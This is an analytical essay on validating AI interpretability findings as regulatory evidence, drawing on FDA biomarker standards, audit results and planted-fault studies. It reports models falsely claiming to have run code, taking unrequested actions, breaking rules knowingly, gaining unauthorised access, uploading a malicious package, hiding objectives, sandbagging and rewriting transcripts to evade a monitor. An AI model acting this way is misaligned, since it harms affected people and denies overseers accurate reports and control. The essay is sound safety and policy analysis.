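Some of the results sound alarming. The model sometimes took a consequential action that the user hadn't asked for while its activations represented the user as having approved it. In other cases it reasoned at length about whether to do something harmful, although the descriptions suggested it had already decided before it started reasoning. It also broke rules and described this as routine while internally representing it as wrong.

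In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and told the user that the second version won decisively in its runs, although it had no way to run code. The descriptions of its activations at that point referred to an invented experiment. In another transcript, a simulated user became heavily dependent on the model over many months. The model behaved well, encouraging the user to talk to friends and a therapist. But the descriptions repeatedly referred to a graded exercise, even though nobody had mentioned grading.

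Anthropic concluded that these patterns resembled those in earlier models and were not signs of significant misalignment. It had faced a similar situation with the previous generation, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its activations indicated it was aware that it was breaking the rules.

The audit adds less to a release decision than the examples suggest. The model's behaviour had already drawn attention to the transcripts, so the descriptions mostly added information about why it behaved that way. They don't show how often similar discrepancies occur when behaviour looks normal. The activations also came from an early version of the model, which Anthropic then trained further, so the audit can't show whether the released version is safe.

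### What did change Anthropic's decisions

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, largely because of its capabilities. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave a limited set of partners access for cyber defence. The company's safety policy did not require these restrictions.

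Anthropic also considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far. The concern was that people would misuse its abilities, so even interpretability results showing no problems inside the model would not have resolved that concern.

For the first time, Anthropic set aside 24 hours for an alignment review before letting employees widely use an early version of the model. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February. Anthropic introduced this short delay to collect evidence, not in response to a finding.

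Events outside the laboratory's planned measurements have had more influence. In its September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. The torsade withdrawals likewise began with reports of real cases.

### Who else would have to be convinced

Under current law, a developer rarely has to persuade anyone before releasing a model. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish their safety framework and a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, and to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They don't need the state's approval, and they can choose whether to include interpretability findings in these disclosures.

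The European Union's AI Act requires more documents. Annex IV lists the technical documentation for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A developer must describe the system's general logic, its testing procedures and its measures of accuracy and robustness, and keep signed test reports. The annex doesn't require evidence about the system's internal activity. It mentions interpretation only in the sense of helping the people who use a system interpret its outputs.

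A separate annex, Annex XI, covers general-purpose models such as Claude. For the most powerful of these, developers must describe how they evaluated the model, whether with public test protocols or other methods, and what they found. Interpretability analysis could count as one of the other methods, but developers are not required to provide it.

The European Commission can also evaluate a general-purpose model itself, and can request access beyond ordinary use. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer for safeguards. It can also ask a developer to restrict or recall a model. An interpretability finding might help the Commission justify such requests, though this is an inference from the wording of the law.

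Governments may act before there is a settled standard of evidence. *Fable*, a personal essay, describes a government directive that switched off Fable 5 in 2026, but this doesn't show that interpretability findings played a part.

In the United States, proposals would give outsiders a larger role. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory third-party tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he also called for evaluators inside the laboratories, government power to block risky training, and a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Evaluators inside a laboratory would be much better placed to study activations than outsiders who can only send prompts, if the developer let them.

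On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

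The effect of an interpretability finding would depend heavily on who had the burden of proof. Suppose that only 9% of interpretability alarms were correct, as in the invented drug example. If the developer had to prove its model safe, a regulator could reasonably hold the model back until the developer explained the alarm. If the government had to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to rely in court on an alarm that was probably false.

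Even if activations correctly indicate that a model is concealing something, that might not be enough for a court, which would also want to know what harm would follow and how soon. Behavioural tests and records of real incidents are more likely to provide that information.

### Developers judging their own evidence

The FDA qualifies biomarkers on evidence that someone else submits, whereas Anthropic chooses and applies the interpretability methods, interprets the results and decides whether to release its own product. Anthropic may be correct when it judges that a finding is not a serious concern, but that judgment isn't acceptance in the regulatory sense, and no government or other developer has to rely on it.

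Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related complaint in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November system card. He argues that Anthropic collects a lot of data, but that its final judgments of risk, including whether the new model has crossed a threshold, come down to "vibes". For biological weapons, he wants the company to explain what result would have crossed the threshold. He thinks most of the decisions are good and tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low. In an earlier review, *Claude Opus 4.6*, he supported that model's release but warned that the process behind it was breaking down.

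A post on the forum LessWrong, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, objects that the evaluators are largely from the same model family as the model they evaluate. If the evaluators share that model's assumptions, their agreement is weak evidence. The post praises Anthropic's openness about its limits and argues that some conclusions are too confident, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. The objection also applies to the audit of Mythos 5.1, because Claude models both searched for discrepancies and sorted them.

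Anthropic tested one version of this problem by asking Mythos 5.1 to grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, varying whether they were attributed to Claude or to another company's model. The grades were more lenient for Claude, but only by 0.1 points out of 10. This result is reassuring about favouritism but provides little evidence about shared blind spots, because a grader that can't recognise a fault will miss it whichever model the transcript is attributed to.

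Anthropic also gives its models to outside testers, including government organisations, and takes their results into account. It publishes many unfavourable findings, and it gave up sales by withholding Mythos Preview. Someone from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal use of Claude. Anthropic reports that the exercise exposed several new weaknesses, some of which it has since fixed. That system monitors what models write and do, and a similar outside test of the methods that read activations would be closer to what the FDA expects before it accepts a biomarker.

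## Whether interpretability measurements are repeatable and find known faults

Interpretability tools have had little analytical validation, meaning evidence that their readings are accurate and repeatable. Regulators want this evidence first when they assess a biomarker test. Published tests suggest that detailed explanations of how a model works depend heavily on the analyst's choices. Tools that read activations have found some faults that researchers planted in models, but methods that use only prompts have often found more.

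### One model, nine explanations

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how far competent analysts could disagree about the same model, GPT-2 small, which dates from 2019. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary".

Mahale looked for the circuit that produces the answer. This search requires several decisions, such as how to disable a component. An analyst can set the component's activations to zero, or replace them with an average or with values from another sentence. Mahale varied seven of these decisions, using only options from published software, and fixed the plan in advance. One method of finding circuits crashed, leaving 15,840 combinations of settings. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the rule for choosing its size, so 7,561 gave a usable result.

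A program then turned each circuit into a short statement that a company might file under Annex IV of the EU's AI Act. The statement gave the part of the model that contributed most (early, middle or late layers) and the size of the circuit. The program produced nine different statements. The most common, at 41.1%, described a large circuit in the early layers, and the next, at 28.5%, described a small circuit in the late layers. These two statements contradict each other, but a company could have filed either one and cited a published method in support.

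Mahale's main measure is the *flip rate*, the chance that two analyses picked at random lead to different statements. Suppose ten analysts study a model, and five of them credit the early layers, three the late layers and two the middle layers. The ten analysts form 45 pairs. Of these, 14 agree (10 in the early group, 3 in the late group and 1 in the middle group) and 31 disagree, so the flip rate is 31/45, or 69%.

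In Mahale's study it was 73.2%. With nine possible statements it could not have been much above 89%. Fixing one choice at a time helped less than one might hope:

| What Mahale held fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| The way of disabling components | 70.1% |
| The measure of the circuit's performance | 59.4% |
| The circuit's size, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

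The random sample of prompts hardly affected the results, but the choice of measurement method did, even among reputable methods. It is as if several clinics each measured bone in a different accepted way and reached different diagnoses.

Mahale's comparison of which sentences each circuit got right gives little support to the defence that the circuits are different descriptions of the same mechanism. Two circuits agreed on about 60% of sentences, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given how often each was right. The typical pair also shared only 4% of their connections.

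The circuits still contained some information. Among circuits of equal size, the flip rate was 27.5% for the ones Mahale's methods found and 42.3% for random ones. (Pooling all sizes reverses this comparison, because very large random circuits touch every component and so always produce the same statement.)

### A rule for filing an explanation

Mahale proposes that a company should list every defensible way of doing the analysis, run them all, and file a statement only if enough of them support it. Mahale considered tolerances of 20%, 10% and 5%, which would require at least 80%, 90% and 95% of the analyses, respectively, to give the same statement. The most common statement about GPT-2 small came from 41.1% of the analyses, so it failed at all three tolerances. A much vaguer statement, with only two possible versions, reached 73% and also failed.

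The rule is attractive because a regulator could apply it without deciding which analysis is correct. But it measures agreement, and analysts can agree on something false. A company could also make its explanation look more stable by leaving methods that give conflicting results off the list, although Mahale would require a citation for each option.

A regulator could instead dictate every setting, as the FDA does for bone density by specifying the type of scan, the part of the body and the period. Analysts would then presumably agree. But the FDA could check its chosen measurement against fractures in thousands of women, and nobody knows which of Mahale's settings gives the true explanation of GPT-2 small.

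The study covers one task and one small, old model with 156 components. Mahale doesn't claim to know whether the flip rate would rise or fall in larger models, which have many more components. Also, 52% of the usable results relied on just one of the four performance measures. Mahale has planned a replication on another small model, Pythia-160m, and set the criteria for success in advance. Both models are far smaller than those that developers now release.

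### Five things to check

Repeatability is one of five properties that Barez and colleagues want researchers to report for any interpretability method:

| Property | What it means | One way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | The parts that the method scores as important really do affect the behaviour | Disable them and compare the effect with the scores |
| Completeness | The explanation covers most of the behaviour | Count the prompts on which these parts make a difference |
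| Stability | The finding survives changes that shouldn't matter | Repeat the analysis with reworded prompts and other settings |
| Causal validity | The parts are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and specific to it | Disable the parts, then disable everything else |
| Human interpretability | The explanation helps people | Ask people to predict the model's behaviour with and without it |

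Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly, and researchers think they have found the circuit responsible. When they disable the circuit, accuracy falls to 18%. The necessity score is the share of performance lost, 1 − 18/90, or 80%. When they disable everything except the circuit, accuracy is 45%, so the sufficiency score is 45/90, or 50%. The circuit matters, but the model also needs other parts to reach its full accuracy. The researchers should also repeat both tests on random circuits of the same size, because disabling a large enough part of any model will damage it.

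Barez and colleagues set no pass marks and accept that any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary until researchers calibrate it. Testing all five properties is also expensive, particularly the studies with people. Still, the list would make it harder for a developer to report only the test its method passes. Barez and colleagues complain that published work often shows selected examples and leaves out failures and simple baselines.

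Sparse autoencoders also have a problem that repeating the analysis can't solve. Their features describe an approximate reconstruction of a model's activations, not the activations themselves. Some newer methods replace whole stages of the model's computation with a simplified copy. Two networks can produce the same outputs in different ways, so the copy may add mechanisms or leave out some of the original's.

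This matters most for reassuring findings, such as when researchers search the copy and find no circuit for deception. They can't extend that finding to the original without evidence that the two networks work alike. Barez and colleagues suggest swapping activations between inputs in both networks and checking that the outputs change in the same way. They would also like a mathematical limit on how much the computations can differ when the copy reproduces the activations to a given accuracy, but nobody has a satisfactory one yet.

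### Searching for planted faults

Researchers can test accuracy as well as repeatability if they know the right answer in advance. They train a fault into a model, give the model to investigators who don't know what the fault is, and count how often the investigators find it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an exercise of this kind in 2025. Their model had learned to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of investigators identified this hidden objective. Sparse autoencoders were among several techniques available, so the result doesn't show how much access to activations contributed. In another 2025 exercise, the organisers trained models to hide their abilities, and ten detection methods, including probes, failed to identify those models reliably.

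People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built an AI investigator and 56 models for it to examine. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and was further trained not to admit it. In each round, the investigator can chat with the model and has at most one extra tool. It then makes ten guesses and succeeds if any is right.

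In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues later tested another tool on the same models. They used hundreds of models with known planted behaviours to train an add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. Attaching the add-on requires access to the model's internals, but the investigator reads only the model's words.

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
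| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Best tool that reads or alters activations | 44% |
| A second AI that writes many openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58% |
| The add-on for self-description | 59% |

The last two figures are too close to rank because Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the best earlier tool, while Sheshadri and colleagues report 58%.

The benefit of internal access also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On the easiest group of models, tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, the same tools lowered the rate by three or four percentage points. Some tools distracted the investigator. For example, steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have.

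Interpretability tools helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator spotted this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features suggested asking about regulation. But the investigator spotted it in 15 of 16 attempts with two of the methods that use only prompts.

Even a good tool can find a model's planted habits and miss the objective behind them. Shenoy and colleagues applied their add-on to a replica of the 2025 model with the hidden objective. The model's answers revealed 16 of its 52 planted habits but never its aim of getting high scores from the scoring program.

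*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) is a more controlled test with 720 small models. Each had learned a hidden rule for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. When the model gave no explanations, the investigator was right 75.0% of the time without access to the model's internals. The best internal tool, which estimates how much each fact pushes the decision, raised this to 79.7%. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing didn't reliably help. When the researchers had trained the model to explain its rule honestly, asking it worked better than any internal tool.

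### What a planted fault can stand for

A method that finds a planted fault can detect at least one real pattern in a model's behaviour, and researchers can measure its false alarms on models without the fault. But its success rate on planted faults is a poor guide to its success on natural ones, partly because that rate depends on how the researchers planted the faults.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted the same harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models by several methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles, which describe activations in words, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models that had learned it directly. The rate fell to 16.3% in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers, and to 10.8%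 when the researchers mixed the quirk into the model's normal training, which is probably closest to how a natural fault would arise.

Those results suggest that planted faults make the tools look too good, but planting can also make them look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the training used to plant faults often damages the model. Some models repeated themselves in ordinary conversation. The researchers used a gentler method to retrain 80 models with rules from the Pando test, and compared how well nine tools worked before and after. One tool, which translates intermediate activations into likely next words, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Damage to the models may therefore explain part of the tools' poor results in Pando. Because planting can bias results in either direction, researchers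 cannot estimate a tool's success rate on natural faults by simply lowering its rate on planted ones.

Researchers also need to confirm that the fault is there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from the AuditBench collection before testing a new method on them. A model passed if it showed its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. The new method worked on all seven, but with so few models, that result is statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 60%.

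Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd behaviour that models showed without special training, instead of planting faults, and looked for its causes by editing the prompts. One model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only one of 30, so the original names had caused the mistake.

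An AI predictor then predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders did not improve its predictions, although all three had helped in exercises with planted faults. Anthropic used all three on models it released in 2026. Their outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely stated that one caused the other. The test covered only explanations of behaviour that the predictor could already see, and it excluded steering and other tools that interfere with the model. The tools might do better at finding behaviour that nobody has noticed.

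### Evidence that auditors misread

An accurate tool is of little use if auditors misread its output. In the AuditBench tests, the investigator sometimes had features that clearly indicated the planted fault but still asked about something else.

Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested how an AI auditor uses internal evidence. The auditor had to report what a passage from an AI law or policy requires. Along with the passage, it could receive notes on the text, readings from inside a second model that had processed the passage, or both. As a control, Yoo sometimes swapped in readings from a different passage without telling the auditor. The whole experiment produced 600 reports on 60 passages. Human reviewers scored the main groups from 1 to 5, where a high score is good except for misuse:

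| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the text | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal readings | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal readings from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

With the wrong readings, 39 of the 60 reports still scored at least 4 for correctness while citing irrelevant evidence. Only three of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. The auditor cited the wrong readings almost as often as the right ones, so a long list of citations to a model's internals does not indicate that a report is good.

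The auditor was a small model, and Yoo didn't test whether people would make the same mistake. The passage also contained the answer, so the internal readings had little to add. The readings could matter much more in an audit for hidden faults, where mistakes would also be harder to spot. Before relying on an AI-written audit, a regulator could use the same control: ask the developer to rerun the audit with readings from the wrong model and see whether the conclusions change.

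### Validating a narrow probe

Doctors could rely on hip scans long before anyone could fully explain how bones break. Developers might likewise validate a probe for one property, such as whether a known trigger is active, before they can explain a whole model. Barez and colleagues describe probes as needing little compute and being relatively robust, but providing only a coarse understanding. Mahale's results are about circuits and don't show that probes are equally unstable.

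A probe also has fewer settings to standardise. A protocol could fix the layer, the training examples, the cutoff and the test prompts, and a second laboratory could then try to reproduce the readings. Because a probe gives a yes-or-no answer, researchers can check it against models they know to have or lack the fault. The low success rates in AuditBench don't show how accurate such a probe would be, because those investigators had to identify the fault as well as detect it.

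The number of test models needed is manageable. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a probe catches at least 90% of faults of a certain kind, the standard the FDA suggested for the liver marker GLDH. Catching 29 faults in a row would be enough, because a probe that caught only 90% would have about a 4.7% chance of doing so. With one miss, the probe would need to catch 45 out of 46. The cases have to be independent, so the 56 AuditBench models would not count as 56 cases, because they share 14 behaviours and one original model. The regulator would also want faults planted in several ways, including those hardest for activation oracles to detect, and enough models without faults to measure false alarms.

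This proposal rests on an analogy with drugs. A validated probe would have a narrow context of use and could miss any fault its designers hadn't thought of. Whether its readings predict harm after release would have to be tested separately. Barez and colleagues warn that monitoring tools can become much less reliable on inputs unlike those used to develop them, and Szablewski and colleagues note that success on one underlying model doesn't guarantee success on another. A hip scanner can measure next year's patients without being validated again, but a developer would have to retrain and recheck its probe for each new model, and Anthropic alone released at least five in 2026.

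## Whether an interpretability finding can be shown to predict harm after release

Clinical validation of a probe would test whether models with a bad reading later do more harm than models with a good one. The SABRE project could check bone density against trials that had counted fractures, but nobody seems to have published an equivalent set of outcomes for interpretability findings. The closest attempts use tests of models' behaviour.

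### Choosing an outcome

The predicted outcome could be harmful incidents, misconduct in everyday use, or serious faults that researchers discover later. Incidents are closest to what people care about, but public records of them are rough. For example, the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards includes *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry about a risk report in which Anthropic disclosed a model it didn't plan to release. A count of the monitor's entries would mix warnings like this one with cases of real damage.

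Developers' own records can also be incomplete. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic described three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests, and a setup mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts, but in August it found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. This incident had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so anyone who checked that model's record in the six months after its February release would have found no such incident. According to Anthropic's September assessment, a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

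All four incidents happened during testing, so a strict count of harm after release would exclude them, even though the victims were real. Before looking at the data, researchers would have to set rules for which incidents count.

Counting the faults that researchers find after release is even harder, because the count depends on how thoroughly they search. If they search with the same interpretability tools they are trying to validate, agreement between the original finding and the later faults proves very little.

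### Forecasting misconduct

Everyday misconduct is common enough to measure. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast it for OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misconduct in these replies, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, the team ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model.

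Across three releases, the forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some kinds of misconduct are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall. The simulation was more useful when rates had changed. Its forecast was closer than the no-change assumption for eight of the eleven kinds of misconduct that had become more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5.

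The team's worst forecast was of how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured 35.2.

This is probably the closest existing work to clinical validation for AI models, but it does not use interpretability. Researchers could extend it by recording activations during the simulated conversations and checking whether they improve the forecast. This extension is inferred from the method, and the team did not try it. Zhong and colleagues warn that a tool can look useful only because it leads investigators to ask better questions, so they recommend comparing it with a method that has the same transcripts and budget but no access to the model's internals.

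### Readings taken after the fact

The cybersecurity incidents let Anthropic compare internal readings with real misconduct. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. The model kept writing that the internet was simulated.

Anthropic examined 234 actions where the model had described its surroundings as simulated. For 44 of them, a natural language autoencoder's description of the activations indicated that the surroundings were real. A second tool detected activations resembling those that usually come before words such as "perhaps". These appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences calling the environment simulated, and at 8.2% in comparison text. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive and thinks they only weakly suggest that the model had doubts it didn't express.

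Clearer readings would still not have shown that the tools can predict harm, because Anthropic took them after it knew what had happened. This is like studying heart recordings only from patients who have died. Researchers would also need readings from many models that behaved well, and to commit to a prediction in advance.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a finding can be falsifiable and reproducible and still not justify any action. In its example, one explanation of how a machine translation model handles gender is that it relies on a person's profession, and another is that it uses gender directly. Both explanations can be reproducible, so researchers have to test what each predicts on unfamiliar inputs.

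Anthropic's earlier tests had found milder versions of the behaviour seen in the incidents, but the company says its pre-release checks "did not warn us" of misconduct this severe.

### Deciding from past changes

To test trial-level surrogacy, researchers would need to study many changes to models and measure how each one affects the internal reading and harm. A change could be a whole new model or one alteration to the training.

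Anthropic has one comparison that somewhat resembles a trial. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible and one without. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic chose that version because employees found it more usable. Anthropic now thinks that removing the exercises was a mistake and probably made the model behave worse. But the versions also differed in another part of their training, and only one was released. Even a clean comparison would have added only one data point to the plot.

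Mårten Schultzberg of Spotify worked out what a company could do with many such dots in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*. His rule sorts each proposed change to an AI product into one of three groups, using its effect on a test score:

- Ship the change if there is at most a 10% chance that it fails to help users.
- Reject it if there is at most a 10% chance that it helps them.
- Otherwise, run a live test, in which a random group of users gets the change and the company compares them with everyone else.

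(A company can choose a figure other than 10%.)

He illustrates the rule with an invented customer-support chatbot. The test score is the share of sample replies that a judge marks as correct, and the real outcome is the share of customers whose problem is solved without a human agent or a second request within a week. The company has records of 200 past changes, and the true effects on the score explain 60% of the variation in the true effects on the outcome. His model then gives these results, in percentage points:

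| Change in test score | Predicted change in problems solved | Chance that it doesn't help | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.37 | 96% | Reject |
| 0 | 0.00 | 49% | Live test |
| +2 | +0.19 | 19% | Live test |
| +4 | +0.38 | 4% | Ship |

The company would ship about 14% of changes, reject 6% and run live tests on the other 80%. It would need that many live tests even though the relationship in this example is stronger than the one SABRE found between bone density and hip fractures (an R-squared of 0.60 compared with 0.41).

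Schultzberg applied the rule to real data on 183 headline changes from the archive of Upworthy, an online publisher that had tested different headlines on its readers. An AI judge scored how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. The R-squared was 0.023. A headline would have needed to gain 134 points on a 100-point scale to qualify for shipping, so the rule required a live test for all 183 changes.

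Clarity didn't predict clicks, which isn't very surprising. The judge's scores were precise, so noisy measurement wasn't the problem. A judge asked to predict clicks might do better.

A careless choice of data can also make a proxy look good. In one of Schultzberg's constructed examples, a test predicts nothing within either of two kinds of change, but pooling the data from both gives an R-squared of 0.81. An AI developer might make this mistake by plotting small adjustments and entirely new models together.

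The study is about product metrics such as clicks, not catastrophic harm. A publisher can test a worse headline on some of its readers without hurting them, but a developer can't responsibly test a possibly dangerous model on a random group of users. The randomized test that Schultzberg's rule relied on for every headline may therefore not be available for such a model.

### When outcomes stop arriving

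Relying on a proxy also reduces the evidence about whether it works. If a company ships high-scoring changes without a live test, it doesn't measure what those changes do. The score could stop predicting the outcome for them while the remaining live tests look normal. Schultzberg proves that, without further checks, the live-test data are compatible with any failure rate from 0% to 100% among the changes shipped without a test.

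He simulated a company whose proxy breaks, so that beyond a certain point higher scores go with worse outcomes. The company had accepted a 10% risk that a shipped change would fail to help, but after the break the actual risk was 31%. A monitor that watched only the ordinary live tests detected the break in 1.7% of simulations.

His remedy is to pick some of the high-scoring changes at random and run live tests on them anyway. When the simulated company tested 40% of them this way, it detected the break in 96% of simulations, typically after three or four rounds of decisions. The choice has to be random because staff might otherwise pick the changes they already doubted, and the results wouldn't represent the rest.

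Interpretability findings would create a similar blind spot, though this is an inference from Schultzberg's work. A developer that withholds every model with a bad reading never learns which readings were false alarms. Releasing some of those models at random would be indefensible if the readings concerned catastrophic harm. The developer could instead run long trials in a sealed environment on random samples of models with bad and good readings. These trials would still carry some risk, because the models in Anthropic's four incidents were also supposed to be in sealed environments.

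Public data are unlikely to fill the gap soon. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco cite a March 2026 report by NIST, the US standards agency, which found that monitoring after release is much less developed than testing before it. They conclude that there is little basis for knowing whether the earlier tests remain accurate once people use a model.

### Twenty clean releases

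Suppose a developer examines 20 models, judges their internals clean and releases them, and none causes a serious incident. With 95% confidence, this record rules out only incident rates above about 14%. If every release had a 14% chance of a serious incident, the chance of 20 in a row without one would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%.

The developer would need 299 releases in a row without an incident to bring the limit down to 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies the same reasoning, which goes back to a 1983 paper, to test prompts.

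The record also can't show whether the readings helped, because there are no releases with bad readings for comparison. Suppose the developer had also released five models with bad readings, and one of them caused an incident. The readings could appear to have worked just by chance, because an incident equally likely to happen to any of the 25 models would have a 20% chance of happening to one of those five.

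The 14% limit assumes that the releases are independent, which they aren't. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report describes a programming error that gave the software scoring a model's training access to the model's private reasoning. The error affected about 8% of one type of training for Mythos Preview, as well as Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also trains new models partly on transcripts from older ones. Models with so much in common could easily share a fault. If the 20 releases amounted to only four independent ones, the limit would rise from 14% to 53%.

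The releases also differ from one another. Anthropic argues that its earlier models probably had no dangerous hidden goals, because nobody had seen warning signs and the models weren't good enough at deception to hide such goals. It gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview, which was a bigger advance than previous releases. A model that could hide its goals for months would also show no warning signs during that time.

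Safeguards also vary. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months. A model's record depends partly on the filters around it, so a good record with filters might not continue without them.

If the developer later found that one of the 20 models had caused a serious incident, as Anthropic did with its fourth case, the limit would rise to about 22%.

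### Training against the detector

Drug companies look for compounds that improve a surrogate, but a patient's body doesn't learn what the laboratory is measuring. An AI model can learn something like this if its developer trains it against a detector. Training reinforces any change that raises the model's score, so if an alarm from a probe lowers that score, training can either remove the fault or change how the model represents it so that the probe misses it.

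This can happen even if the alarm is never part of the score. Suppose a probe flags a model, and the developer keeps changing the training until the alarm stops. Each change has a 10% chance of removing the fault and a 10% chance of only hiding it from the probe. When the alarm stops, the fault will still be there half the time, however accurate the probe was at the start.

Anthropic says in its April report that it doesn't train its models against monitors that read activations. It lists two exceptions to its wider policy, a programming error and some filtering of training examples, both of which involved the models' written reasoning. It also keeps its main monitoring and audits separate from the work of fixing problems. When the monitoring or an audit reveals a fault, staff build a simpler test that recreates it, then try to fix it with training examples that resemble neither that test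 nor the check that found the fault. The audits still influence training indirectly because they determine which faults get fixed. Anthropic judged that there was a low risk that Mythos Preview had merely learned to pass its alignment tests.

The same report gives a rough idea of how pressure can weaken a detector. Anthropic took transcripts of a model cheating that its training monitor reliably caught, and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to look less suspicious. After one attempt, the monitor still caught every kind of cheating often enough to report a severe problem. When Mythos Preview had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning, the detection rate fell below that level for about 40% of the kinds of cheating. This monitor reads text, so a probe might hold up better or worse. Anthropic also considers the test unrealistically harsh, because the company doesn't train against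 the monitor.

A validation study would therefore have to include the pressure that developers create when they optimise an interpretability measure. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a conference talk, argues that a correlation doesn't show whether a proxy and its target will keep improving together as developers optimise the proxy further. Once gains in the proxy no longer match gains in the target, further optimisation is useless. Researchers could look for that point by planting faults in models, training the models against a probe, and checking regularly whether the faults are still there.

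Developers can also adapt to a test deliberately. Gasser and colleagues recall that Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect an emissions test and change how the car ran during it. They recommend that every major evaluation framework expire unless someone has shown that it still works.

### Running the same model again

AI researchers can restart a model from any point in a transcript, change what it sees and run it as often as they like. This gives them a large advantage over doctors, who cannot return a patient to the day before a heart attack and try a different drug.

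In one of the four incidents, an internal research model recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs. The incident record alone suggests that the model stops once it realises the harm is real.

Anthropic also restarted Mythos 5 from just before it committed to uploading the malicious package, and added evidence that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from 11%, but it went outside the test's boundaries in about 45% of runs with or without the added evidence. It abandoned its original route for the upload only when a line of text stated outright that the system was on the public internet. If the model's internal recognition that a target might be real follows the same pattern as its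 written acknowledgement, a probe for that recognition would be a poor surrogate for harm. Researchers could check this by steering the internal representation and seeing whether the model's actions change.

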